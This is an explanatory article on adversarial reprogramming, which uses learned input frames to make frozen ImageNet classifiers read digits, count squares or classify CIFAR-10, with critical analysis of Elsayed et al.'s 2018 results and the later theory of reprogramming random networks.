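# Adversarial reprogramming: making a trained classifier perform an unrelated task

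## What adversarial reprogramming is

Adversarial reprogramming is a machine learning technique for making a trained neural network perform a task it wasn't trained for, without changing the network. The user changes only the input and the way they interpret the output. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein first demonstrated the technique in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), using networks that identify objects in photographs.

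Elsayed and colleagues placed a small image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels on each side, in the middle of a picture 299 pixels on each side. They filled the rest with a particular coloured pattern that looks like noise to a person. When the digit is a 1, one of these networks labels the whole picture "goldfish", which a table fixed in advance pairs with 1. When the digit in the same frame is a 2, the output is "white shark", which the table pairs with 2. The digits were simply matched to the first ten labels on the network's list, counting from zero, so the labels' meanings have nothing to do with the digits. When they made the networks count squares, white shark stood for three squares and ostrich for ten.

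Nobody draws the frame by hand. An optimisation procedure finds it, and the same frame then serves for every digit.

### Weights, gradients and datasets

A classifier takes an input and picks one class from a fixed list. The networks discussed here compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class and output the class with the highest score. When a user sees only the class and not the scores, the output is called a hard label. The output depends on the network's weights, the millions of numbers used in the multiplications and additions that turn pixels into scores.

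Training sets a network's weights. An engineer runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The engineer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

Reprogramming applies the same calculus to the input pixels instead of the weights. The loss has a gradient with respect to these pixels too, so the attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the frame's pixels step by step until "goldfish" becomes the likely output whenever the middle of the picture holds a 1. A frame of the size above has roughly 266,000 adjustable colour values, enough to make memorisation a concern. Papers therefore report both training accuracy, the share of correct answers on the examples used to shape the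 frame, and test accuracy, the share on examples kept out of that process. From here on, reprogramming accuracy means test accuracy on the new task.

Research on adversarial reprogramming often uses three datasets. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and most of the networks that researchers reprogram were trained on it. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and is much harder. The 2018 networks reached about 95 to 98% accuracy on MNIST but only 59 to 69% on CIFAR-10.

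### The general form

The digit example has the form

answer = h(f(g(x)))

where x is the handwritten digit. The function f is the source network, with its weights frozen, and naming objects in photographs is its source task. Reading digits is the target task. The input transformation g turns a target example into a valid input for f. Here it centres the digit and adds the frame, and the learned pattern in that frame is the program. The output mapping h turns the network's output into a target answer, here by looking it up in the table. Together g and h make up the wrapper.

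Elsayed and colleagues wrote the same composition with different letters. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026), the most recent formal treatment, starts from the set of all predictors that can be obtained by varying g and h within chosen limits while f stays fixed, and treats learning as a search through that set. The order of the three steps matters because the output mapping receives only the network's output. If the network classifies both a 1 and a 7 as "goldfish" and returns only hard labels, no output mapping can tell them apart.

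Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, adds that the target input should be no larger than the source input, and that the target task should have no more classes than the source task. Classifying digits with an ImageNet network easily meets both conditions.

The functions g and h must be simple, because otherwise they could do the new task without the source network's help. If g could be any function, it could recognise the digit and output a photograph of a goldfish whenever the digit was a 1. The formula would still hold and the accuracy would be excellent, but the source network would have contributed nothing to recognising the digits. The 2018 experiments avoid this by keeping both functions very simple. Once the program exists, the user adds one stored pattern to each input and looks up one label, "leaving the majority of computation to the target network", as Elsayed and colleagues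 put it.

### What sets it apart from neighbouring methods

The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can change to a class of the attacker's choice, often with only a minimal alteration. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Both kinds produce one wrong answer on one input, such as a photograph of a cat classified as "computer".

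In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker fixes the program once, and it works on digits the attacker has never looked at. Elsayed and colleagues distinguish their method by the fact that the attacker need not compute the desired output for each new input. An attacker could instead alter each handwritten 1 separately so that the network outputs "goldfish", the label that stands for 1. But to choose that label, the attacker would already have to know that the digit was a 1, so there would be no reason to use the network.

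The idea of using a single pattern for all inputs predates 2018. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one faint pattern that would make a classifier mislabel most photographs. They limited the change in each pixel value to 10, compared with a maximum of about 250 in an average image, and added the pattern to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The predicted label changed for 93.7% of the images with the VGG-F network and for 84.0% with the much deeper ResNet-152.

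A universal perturbation and an adversarial program are each the same for every input, but they have nearly opposite effects. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that photographs with a universal perturbation mostly received one of a handful of "dominant" labels, whatever they showed. The perturbation wipes out differences between inputs, while a program has to keep the differences that matter for the target task, so that a 1 and a 7 get different labels. A program can also be as strong and visible as one likes, since it usually doesn't have to fool a human viewer.

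Engineers with no hostile purpose can also reuse a network through fine-tuning or linear probing. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and changes the network's weights. Linear probing leaves the weights alone and trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations, usually from the layer before the last. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, sort the methods by what they adapt: fine-tuning adapts the parameters, linear probing adapts the model's outputs, and reprogramming adapts the data. Fine-tuning needs the weights and linear probing needs the activations, but a finished program needs only black-box access, meaning that the user can send inputs and see outputs. Finding the program is harder without the weights, and the 2018 paper assumed an attacker who has them.

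Reprogramming can overlap with linear probing. Chen allows the output mapping h to be a trainable linear layer, applied to either the network's final output or its penultimate one. In the second case, the mapping is itself a complete linear probe, and the program might contribute little or nothing to a good result. A reported accuracy for a "reprogrammed" network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which h the experiment used. The fixed table used in 2018 doesn't have this problem because it isn't trained.

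### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Elsayed and colleagues connected their method with two older ideas, parasitic computing and "weird machines". Parasitic computing exploits peculiarities in the protocols computers use to communicate, forcing a system to solve a complex problem it wasn't designed for. They cite two works on it, the earlier from 2001. In computer security, "weird machines" are exploits in which carefully crafted inputs run arbitrary code on the targeted computer.

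In all three cases, the attacker sends only inputs, and the receiving system does work that its owner did not intend. Reprogramming differs, according to Elsayed and colleagues, because it does not rely on communication protocols and stays inside the neural network: "we do not gain access to the host computer".

The attacker can change only the network's input. An ImageNet classifier performs the same sequence of arithmetic operations on every image, whether it is a holiday photograph or a digit surrounded by the attacker's pattern. The attacker cannot open a file, start a process or leave anything behind, and the next user's photograph gets the same label that it would have got before. In this sense the word "reprogramming" is an overstatement, because the attacker has only found a region of the network's input space where its fixed behaviour is useful for another task. The attacker can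 still take computing time or use a service for purposes that its provider forbids, and "Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" (2018) raises both concerns.

### Later names: model reprogramming, visual prompting, reprogrammability

Within a few years researchers were using the method as a tool, under the name "model reprogramming". The formula is the same as above, but there is no attacker. In an overview of the field, Chen traces the idea to the 2018 attack, whose accuracy he calls mediocre, and recommends it where data are scarce and no suitable trained network exists. One of his examples is diagnosing autism from graphs of correlations between brain regions. The ImageNet labels tench, goldfish and hammerhead all count as "autism", and a separate group of labels counts as "not autism".

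The term "visual prompting" borrows from language models, where a prompt is text that a user gives the model to get it to do a task. Bahng and colleagues asked whether pixels could play the same role for vision models, and they state that prompting and adversarial reprogramming serve the same purpose under different terms. They resize every target image to the network's full input size and lay a border 30 pixels wide over its edges, a small change from the 2018 frame, which surrounded a smaller image.

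The term "visual prompt" has since come to be used more loosely. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026), a paper on frozen text-recognition models, defines it as a learned transformation of the input's pixels that maximises a frozen model's performance on a specific task. That definition doesn't require the task to be new to the model. A similarly named method, visual prompt tuning, inserts learned vectors into the sequence that a network processes internally, so it requires access to the network's internals. In *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use the two names interchangeably, and propose to reserve "visual prompting" for changes to pixels. Their definition still allows a small trained classifier on top of the network, which brings back the problem of the hidden linear probe.

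*Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), uses the widest grouping. It puts model reprogramming together with prompt tuning and ordinary prompting ("prompt instruction" in the survey), which includes showing a model worked examples in its input. All of these methods leave the weights fixed and manipulate what passes through the network's interfaces. The survey sorts them by whether the manipulation is fixed or learned, where it enters, how it is combined with the data, and how outputs become answers.

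| Family | What the user supplies | Where it enters | How it joins the data | How outputs become answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reprogramming | A learned pattern or function | The raw input, or the embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) | Addition, concatenation or a learned function | A label table or a linear layer |
| Prompt tuning | Learned vectors | The embeddings or deeper layers | Mostly concatenation | A linear layer, a rule for extracting text, or no conversion |
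| Prompt instruction | Instructions, examples or visual marks that a person wrote or chose | The raw input | Mostly concatenation; addition for visual marks | A parsing rule, or no conversion |

The scheme shows that a noisy frame around a digit and a paragraph of instructions to a chatbot occupy the same place in the formula, but it may make them look more alike than they are. Reading digits is plainly a different task from naming objects in photographs. It is arguable whether a prompted task lies outside a large language model's training, because the training text contains a huge variety of tasks. The survey's definition of reprogrammability also includes an explanation of why reprogramming works, which is that the manipulation makes the new task fit features the network has already learned. That explanation may be right, but experiments have to establish it.

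Suppose a wrapped ImageNet network classifies digits with 97% accuracy. There are three possible explanations, and more than one could apply. The trained weights may already compute something about strokes and shapes, or something more general, which the program applies to digits. The wrapper may do most of the classification itself, through g or h, as in the example of the goldfish stock photograph. Or digits may be so easy to tell apart that almost any fixed nonlinear function would work. These explanations predict different results. If the accuracy comes from training, a random network, which has the same architecture but untrained weights, should do much worse under the same wrapper. If it comes from the wrapper, replacing the source network with something trivial should barely affect accuracy. If the task is easy, the random network should do nearly as well as the trained one, and both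 should perform poorly when the task gets harder.

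## The first experiments on ImageNet classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram each of six image classifiers trained on ImageNet to do three tasks: counting squares, reading MNIST digits and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. The weights came from TensorFlow-Slim, a public library of trained models, so nobody had prepared the networks for reprogramming. All six are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Three belong to the Inception family, including one Inception-ResNet hybrid, and three are ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

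### Training the program

For a network whose input is n pixels wide, the attacker starts with an array W of n × n × 3 adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes the program as

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

M is a mask that is 0 where the target image will sit and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which blanks out the centre. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range these networks expect for pixels, so the search can't produce colours that no image could contain. Elsayed's team used the mask only to make the pictures easier to interpret. It isn't essential, and a program could also cover the target image.

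Next, the attacker places the target image in the centre of an otherwise empty picture X̃ and adds the program:

X_adv = X̃ + P

Each of the two terms is zero where the other isn't, so the addition simply puts a frame around the image.

The attacker then needs a measure of how well the frame works. During training the attacker reads the label table backwards, from the correct answer to the label that ought to come out, which for a handwritten 2 is "white shark". The attacker runs the framed 2 through the network, notes the probability that the network gives to "white shark" among all 1,000 labels, and computes

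loss = −log Pr(correct label | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is about 6.9 when the probability is 0.001, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and close to zero when it is 0.99. The probabilities of all 1,000 labels add up to one, so the frame has to lower the probabilities of the 990 unused labels as well as sort the digits among the other ten. The second term is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W, multiplied by a constant λ, which was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other two tasks. It penalises large values to reduce overfitting.

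Finally, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to W and adjusts W with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that chooses a separate step size for each number in W. For Inception V3 on MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 steps with 400 framed digits in each, or about 400 passes through the training set. CIFAR-10 took 300,000 steps.

According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, the team told reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease" but did not release its code, although other people have put implementations on GitHub. The attack is easy in that the procedure is short, but finding the frame takes a lot of computation because every step runs a large network forwards and backwards. Anyone who only wanted a digit classifier could train a small one from scratch with much less computation. The attacker saves computation afterwards, each time they use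 the finished frame.

### What 265,851 adjustable values can do

An input to Inception V3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values. The digit takes up 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of them, which leaves 265,851 for the program. A simple linear classifier that works directly on the digits needs 784 weights, one per pixel, for each of the ten classes, plus one constant per class, or 7,850 numbers in total. The program therefore has about 34 times as many adjustable values as the linear classifier.

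The program adds the same constants to every input, so it is not itself a digit classifier, despite its size. Elsayed and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a bias in the network's first layer, meaning a fixed offset that the layer adds to its result. A linear classifier, by contrast, multiplies each pixel of the digit by a weight, so training can make ink in the middle of the image count against the answer 0. If the whole network were linear, the program's 265,851 values could only add a constant to each label's score, and could not change how the scores respond to the digit. Anything more the program achieves comes through the network's nonlinear steps, and the number of pixels in the frame doesn't tell us how much that is.

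Memorisation can't account for the results on MNIST, because training and test accuracy differ by less than 0.6 percentage points for all six networks, and test accuracy is higher for three of them. The count does matter for whether memorisation is possible. The correct answers for the 60,000 training digits amount to roughly 200,000 bits, and an array of this size could hold them if some frame could make the network output them.

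### Results for the six networks

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The ImageNet column shows each network's accuracy on its source task, and the last row is a version of Inception V3 trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Network | ImageNet | Counting | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 |
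| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 77.6 | not reported | 97.52 | not reported | not reported |

Random guessing would score about 10% on each target task, so the method worked on every network. The Inception networks beat the ResNets on CIFAR-10 by four to ten points. Higher ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably help. Inception V3 did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although two other networks are more accurate on ImageNet, and the 101-layer ResNet beat the slightly more accurate 152-layer one on all three tasks with ordinary images. The smaller gaps may not mean much, because the paper gives a single figure for each combination of network and task, with no spread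 over repeated runs, and the number of images per training step varied between networks.

The experiments included an adversarially trained network to test whether adversarial training defends against reprogramming. This method mixes adversarial examples into the training data so that small malicious changes to an image no longer alter the label the network gives it. It made almost no difference. The defended network got 97.52% of the digits right and the ordinary one 97.53%, a difference of one digit in a test set of 10,000. The settings weren't identical (the defended network's program had 100,000 training steps and a weaker weight penalty), so the defence may have made a working program somewhat harder to find.

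Elsayed and colleagues suggest several reasons why adversarial training failed to prevent reprogramming. A program repurposes the network instead of causing one specific mistake, it can be far stronger than the faint perturbations used in adversarial training, and a defence learned on photographs may not work on pictures of digits.

### Counting squares, or measuring brightness

The highest accuracies in the table are for counting. The team generated 36-by-36-pixel images, each with one to ten white squares with black frames. Each square measured 9 by 9 pixels and occupied one of 16 grid positions. The team sampled 100,000 images to measure accuracy.

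That number makes the test look harder than it was. If each square has a grid cell to itself, there are only 58,650 ways to fill between one and ten of the 16 cells. Training used millions of images, so unless they came from a small fixed set, they probably included nearly every picture that could appear in the test. The paper reports only one accuracy for this task, with no separate figure for training.

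There is also a much easier way to get the right answer than counting. What follows is reasoning from the design of the images, and Elsayed and colleagues do not discuss it. All the squares are the same size and none overlap, so each one changes the total brightness of the image by the same amount. Take the total brightness, subtract that of an image without squares, and divide by the contribution of one square. The result, s, is the number of squares. Now give every possible answer k from 1 to 10 the score

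k·s − k²/2

For an image with three squares, the answer 2 scores 6 − 2 = 4, the answer 3 scores 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and the answer 4 scores 12 − 8 = 4. The correct answer always scores highest, because the score of answer k for an image with s squares is sk − k²/2, which equals s²/2 − (s − k)²/2 and is largest when k equals s. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so a linear classifier could classify every image correctly without using the squares' positions.

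An accuracy of 99.99% on this task is poor evidence that an ImageNet network can count. The network would only need to carry one quantity from its input to its output, such as total brightness or total edge length, both of which grow in proportion to the number of squares. Squares of mixed sizes would have broken the link between brightness and number, but the team tried only one size.

The result still shows precise control over the output. The attacker can't simply assign the weight k to the label for k squares, because the network's fixed weights determine how each label's score reacts to a brighter image. The frame has to make ten unrelated labels, from "tench" to "ostrich", score highest in turn as squares are added. It is surprising that a frame can do this in nearly every case, even if the quantity being measured is trivial.

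### Digits compared with simple classifiers

Reading digits is harder than counting identical squares, but researchers have used MNIST for so long that its difficulty is well known. *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's home page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists a linear classifier with an error rate of 12.0%, or 88.0% accuracy. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) reports somewhat higher accuracy on MNIST for other linear classifiers, with between 91 and 92% for logistic regression and 92.9% for a linear support vector machine.

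*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) helps explain why linear methods stop there. Hajnal checked every pair of digits for a flat boundary with all examples of one digit on one side and all examples of the other on the opposite side. In the training set, such a boundary exists for 38 of the 45 pairs, but not for 2 and 3, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 8, or 7 and 9. If ten linear scores could classify all the training digits correctly, the difference between any two scores would give a boundary for that pair of digits. Since seven pairs have no boundary, no linear classifier of this kind can classify the whole training set correctly.

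The reprogrammed networks reach 95.0 to 97.5% accuracy, clearly above the range for linear classifiers. So the wrapper can't be doing the classifying, because adding a constant and looking up a label can't produce a decision that depends nonlinearly on the digit. The source network must be doing that nonlinear computation. The information about the task must come from the program, because nobody trained the network's weights on MNIST.

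Simple nonlinear methods reach the same level, though. In the *Fashion-MNIST* benchmark, a fully connected network, in which every unit takes in all the outputs of the previous layer, got about 97% on the ordinary digits with 100 hidden units. Such a network has roughly 79,500 weights, fewer than a third of the number of values in the program, while an ImageNet network has millions. LeCun and colleagues list 98.4% for a similar network with 800 hidden units, and 95.0% for a plain nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new digit the label of the most similar training examples. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network designed for digits, reached 99.05%.

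Once reprogrammed, a large network trained on photographs does about as well on MNIST as a very small network trained on digits. MNIST requires only a little nonlinear processing, so we can't tell from a score of 97% whether the source network contributes anything more sophisticated than a hundred hidden units would.

### Photographs of familiar objects

Weak and strong methods differ much more in accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports an error rate of 59.70%, or 40.3% accuracy, for a linear support vector machine on raw pixels. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) lists 42.3% accuracy for another such classifier and 64.81% for its own method, which uses hand-designed features. The reprogrammed networks range from 58.6% to 69.1%, well above what linear classifiers achieve on raw pixels.

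Elsayed and colleagues compare their accuracies with those of "typical fully connected networks", citing *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015). "Typical" understates the comparison, because Lin's team reported record accuracies on CIFAR-10 for methods that don't use the arrangement of the pixels. Their network reached 65.7%, where the best earlier results were 63.1% and 63.9%. A deeper version with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reached 69.62%. Both networks had to be prepared layer by layer before the main training. A simpler network without that preparation reached 56.84%.

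More recent figures are similar. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 alone and got accuracies of 54.2% and 58.1% with the original images. Adding randomly flipped, cropped and blended copies of the images, and training for up to 5,000 passes, raised the best accuracy to 75.4%. A ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, reached 93.2% in the same comparison.

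On CIFAR-10, the best reprogrammed network scores 24 points below a smaller convolutional network that learned the task directly, and no better than the strongest fully connected networks of 2015. This is a weak result because the reprogrammed networks are also convolutional and were trained to name objects in photographs, so CIFAR-10 would be expected to suit them better than digits do. The frame made only limited use of what they had learned about recognising cats and trucks.

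The set-up may be part of the reason. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and covers about 1.1% of the area of the 299-pixel-wide picture around it. ImageNet photographs seldom show their main subject that small. The ten answer labels are also all fish and birds, so even if the network responds to a truck as a truck, the frame has to turn that response into the label of an unrelated animal. The 2018 experiments didn't vary the image size or the labels on this task, so we can't tell from them how much each reduced accuracy.

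### Digits with shuffled pixels

The digit programs may work because digits resemble photographs. Training on photographs produces filters that respond to edges, and digits consist of strokes with edges. Elsayed's team tested this by shuffling the pixels of the digits before placing them in the frame. The new order has to be the same for every digit, since otherwise little besides the amount of ink would be preserved. With a fixed order no information is lost, because each pixel always moves to the same new position, but a person sees only a patch of scattered dots.

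Bachmann and colleagues point out that shuffling pixels in a fixed order makes no difference to a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, but severely harms the performance of a convolutional network, whose filters cover small patches and rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. If the programs depended on stroke detectors, accuracy should have dropped clearly on the shuffled digits.

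The six networks correctly classified between 96.8 and 97.2% of the digits with shuffled pixels. Their average accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 96.4% on ordinary digits. Four of the networks did better on the shuffled digits, including the 50-layer ResNet, whose accuracy rose from 94.96 to 97.17%.

This shows that reprogramming doesn't need the target images to share the spatial structure of photographs, at least for a task as easy as MNIST. Elsayed and colleagues conclude more broadly that a transfer of knowledge between the two kinds of data doesn't explain why the networks are susceptible, which goes a little too far. The programs for ordinary and shuffled digits are different patterns, found in separate searches, and the first may well use stroke detectors that the second can't use. ImageNet training may also give a network useful properties unrelated to images. For example, the paper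 mentions that trained weights may be better scaled than random ones, so that signals survive through many layers.

The result also leaves open the possibility that the source network acts as a generic nonlinear transformation. The network would mix its input values in many nonlinear ways, some of which happen to be useful for telling digits apart, and its original task would hardly matter. This would explain why shuffling does so little harm and why the accuracies are close to those of a small fully connected network.

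Random transformations can be good enough for classifying MNIST. In *HalfNet* (2026), a network whose 64 hidden units had random weights "already achieves good accuracy" on the digits when only its output layer was trained. LeCun and colleagues list a large convolutional network with random features that reached 99.11%. Both results relied on training a classifier on top of the random features, which a fixed label table doesn't allow. They therefore show that a random transformation can preserve what distinguishes the digits, but not that a frame could direct its output to the right ten labels. When Elsayed and colleagues tried their method on random networks, most did far worse than the trained ones. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, later succeeded with untrained networks whose normalisation layers had suitable starting values.

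The team shuffled only the MNIST digits, but shuffled CIFAR-10 images would have made a more informative test. Methods that ignore the arrangement of pixels already exceed 98% on MNIST, so spatial features can add little. On CIFAR-10 the arrangement matters a great deal, as the gap between 75.4% and 93.2% in *Scaling MLPs* suggests. If the accuracy of a reprogrammed Inception V3 had fallen from 69% to 50% on shuffled CIFAR-10 images, that would have been good evidence that its program used spatial features, while an unchanged accuracy would have made the generic reading look much stronger.

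### "Dynamical reuse of neural circuits"

Elsayed and colleagues take their results as a sign of how flexible trained weights are, and suggest that "dynamical reuse of neural circuits" should be practical in modern networks. They see a constructive use for this as well as an attack. If an added input can switch a network from one task to another, several tasks could share the same weights and much of the same computation, and engineers could repurpose a system without retraining it. They relate this idea to research on very large networks whose reusable components switch on or off depending on the input.

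"Reuse of circuits" could mean two things here. The weaker meaning is that one fixed set of weights can perform different functions when given different constant inputs, which the experiments show for three tasks and six networks. The stronger meaning is that parts of the network with an identifiable function in recognising photographs perform a related function in the new task. There is no direct evidence for this, because the team measured only the final answers, not which internal units were active. The shuffled digits are also some evidence against it, since it is hard to think of a component for recognising animals that would help with scattered dots.

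Elsayed and colleagues are more tentative about why accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 and on random networks. The cause may be limits in what a program can express or the difficulty of finding a good one. If expressivity is the problem, no frame would make Inception V3 classify CIFAR-10 at 90%, so a better search would not help. If the problem is optimisation, such a frame exists but Adam failed to find it.

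The training accuracies rule out a third possibility, overfitting, in which a program does very well on the training images and badly on new ones. On CIFAR-10 the programs reached only 60 to 73% on the training images, one to four points above their test accuracy. In the terms of Ye and colleagues' 2026 analysis, the estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of examples, seems small here, so more training images would probably not have helped much. Most of the loss would have to come from approximation error, which is the shortfall of even the best available wrapper, or from a failure of the search. Repeating the search from several starting patterns could have given some indication of whether Adam was getting stuck, but the paper reports only one result per network.

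## How an added pattern redirects fixed weights, even random ones

The arithmetic of the first layer shows why a program acts as a bias there. For a target input x and a program p, a unit with weights w and bias b computes

w·(x + p) + b = w·x + (w·p + b)

where w·x is the sum of the products of weights and input values. Once the search for the program is over, w and p are both fixed, so w·p is a single number, the same for every x. Adding the program to the input is therefore the same as leaving the input alone and changing the unit's bias from b to w·p + b.

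The 2018 program is a frame around the digit, so it contributes nothing to a first-layer unit whose patch lies well inside the digit. Deeper units draw on a wider area of the picture, and some receive signals from both the frame and the digit. The first units to do so add values that depend only on the frame to values that depend on the digit. The frame's share of that sum is the same for every digit, so it acts as a bias there too.

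### Why programs fail on linear models

If the whole model is linear, with weights v_k and a constant c_k for label k, a program changes that label's score to

v_k·x + (v_k·p + c_k)

In a linear model, adding a program to the input doesn't change the weights on x, and Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming has to exploit nonlinear behaviour. With two labels, the linear model chooses one by whether (v₁ − v₂)·x exceeds a threshold, and the program can only move that threshold. It can make the model choose one label more often, or always, but no program will help if v₁ − v₂ gives no weight to the pixels that matter for the target task.

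A linear model with 1,000 labels leaves slightly more room for reprogramming. The user could look for ten labels whose existing weights happen to suit the digits, and use the program to keep the model from choosing the other 990. But the program could only select weights that already suit the task, not improve them.

A constant shift in the scores can be enough for an ordinary adversarial example, which only has to push one score above another for a single photograph. Elsayed and colleagues point out that attacks that treat a deep network as if it were linear can cause many errors. An adversarial program needs more than a constant shift because it has to change how the scores depend on x.

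### A frozen network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how nonlinearity makes this possible. The function ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a frozen network with two input pixels, u₁ and u₂, and the output

ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(2u₂)

The target input is a single number x, which is either 1 or −1. The input transformation copies x into both pixels and adds the program, so the network computes

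ReLU(x + p₁) − ReLU(2x + p₂)

where p₁ is the amount added to u₁, and p₂ is twice the amount added to u₂.

Suppose the user wants a higher output for 1 than for −1. Without a program, x = 1 gives 1 − 2 = −1 and x = −1 gives 0 − 0 = 0, which is the wrong order. Setting p₂ to −10 and leaving p₁ at 0 reverses the order without changing any weights. For x = 1 the output is now ReLU(1) − ReLU(−8) = 1, and for x = −1 it is ReLU(−1) − ReLU(−12) = 0. The large negative bias keeps the unit that doubles its input at zero in both cases, so the output depends only on the other unit, which pushes it in the desired direction.

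Without the two ReLUs, the output would be

(x + p₁) − (2x + p₂) = −x + (p₁ − p₂)

and it would fall by 1 for every increase of 1 in x, whatever the program. With them, the slope depends on which units are active. It is −1 when both are, 1 or −2 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. All these slopes are present in the frozen weights, and the program determines which of them applies to the inputs at hand. It can't produce a slope that isn't there, such as 3.

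In the toy network, a program must be able to set the two biases independently and shift them far enough. With only one pixel, a single shift p would set both biases, and the output would be ReLU(x + p) − ReLU(2x + 2p), which equals −ReLU(x + p) and never rises with x. If the user could change each pixel by at most 0.3, the best program would give 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, so x = 1 would still get the lower output.

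### Suppressing the unhelpful units of a random network

Englert and Lazić used the same mechanism to prove that large random networks can be reprogrammed. They analysed a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLU units and a single output:

N(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x)

In this untrained network, every entry of the weight vectors w_j comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d, and each output weight a_j is either 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The sign of the output determines which of two classes the network predicts.

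The target task imitates MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white. One class has a prototype φ, a pattern of positive and negative values of equal size, and the other class has the opposite pattern, −φ. Each example is made by flipping the sign of each value in its class's prototype with probability 1/2 − τ. When τ is 1/2, every example is a perfect copy, but when τ is 0.05, an example agrees with its prototype in only about 55% of positions, so a smaller τ makes the task harder. Another parameter, the radius ρ, is the length of the example as a vector and works like the contrast of an image.

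Englert and Lazić call a hidden unit "helpful" if a_j(w_j·φ) is positive. Such a unit either responds to the positive prototype and raises the output, or responds to the negative prototype and lowers it, as the task requires. A unit is "unhelpful" if the product is negative, and it has the opposite effect. In the toy network, ReLU(u₁) is helpful and −ReLU(2u₂) is unhelpful. Each unit of a random network is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful, so without a program their contributions tend to cancel.

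The program should therefore leave the helpful units alone and suppress the rest. Englert and Lazić give each helpful unit a bias of 0 and each unhelpful one a bias of

−√(d/|K⁻|)

where |K⁻| is the number of unhelpful units. With 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, of which 50 are unhelpful, this comes to about −14. If the target input consists of values of 1 and −1, then w_j·x follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It will almost never reach 14, so the unhelpful units stay at zero. The helpful ones together compute something close to a multiple of φ·x, which measures how well the example matches the positive prototype.

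The user sets these biases indirectly, by solving k equations, w_j·p = (the desired bias of unit j), for the d pixel values in p. When k is no greater than d, random weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so a solution exists. When k is greater than d, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no exact solution, as in the toy network with one pixel. If the hidden layer is much narrower than the input, the required program p has a length close to √d, so its values have a typical size of about 1. Some of them could still fall outside the permitted range of a pixel, because the proof doesn't limit individual values.

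The formal result, Corollary 1 in the paper, describes what happens as networks grow. Let the width k grow in proportion to d^α, the radius ρ no faster than d^β, and the difficulty 1/τ no faster than d^γ, where the exponents lie between 0 and 1 and the difficulty tends to infinity. If

β < 1 − α/2 and γ < α/2

then the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100% for sufficiently large d. With a width of √d, for example, the radius must grow more slowly than d^(3/4) and the difficulty more slowly than d^(1/4). The limit on the radius is there because strong inputs could reactivate the suppressed units. The limit on difficulty reflects the need for enough helpful units to average out the randomness of their weights. Wider networks can therefore handle harder tasks but tolerate less contrast. Englert and Lazić prove a similar result for target data drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds.

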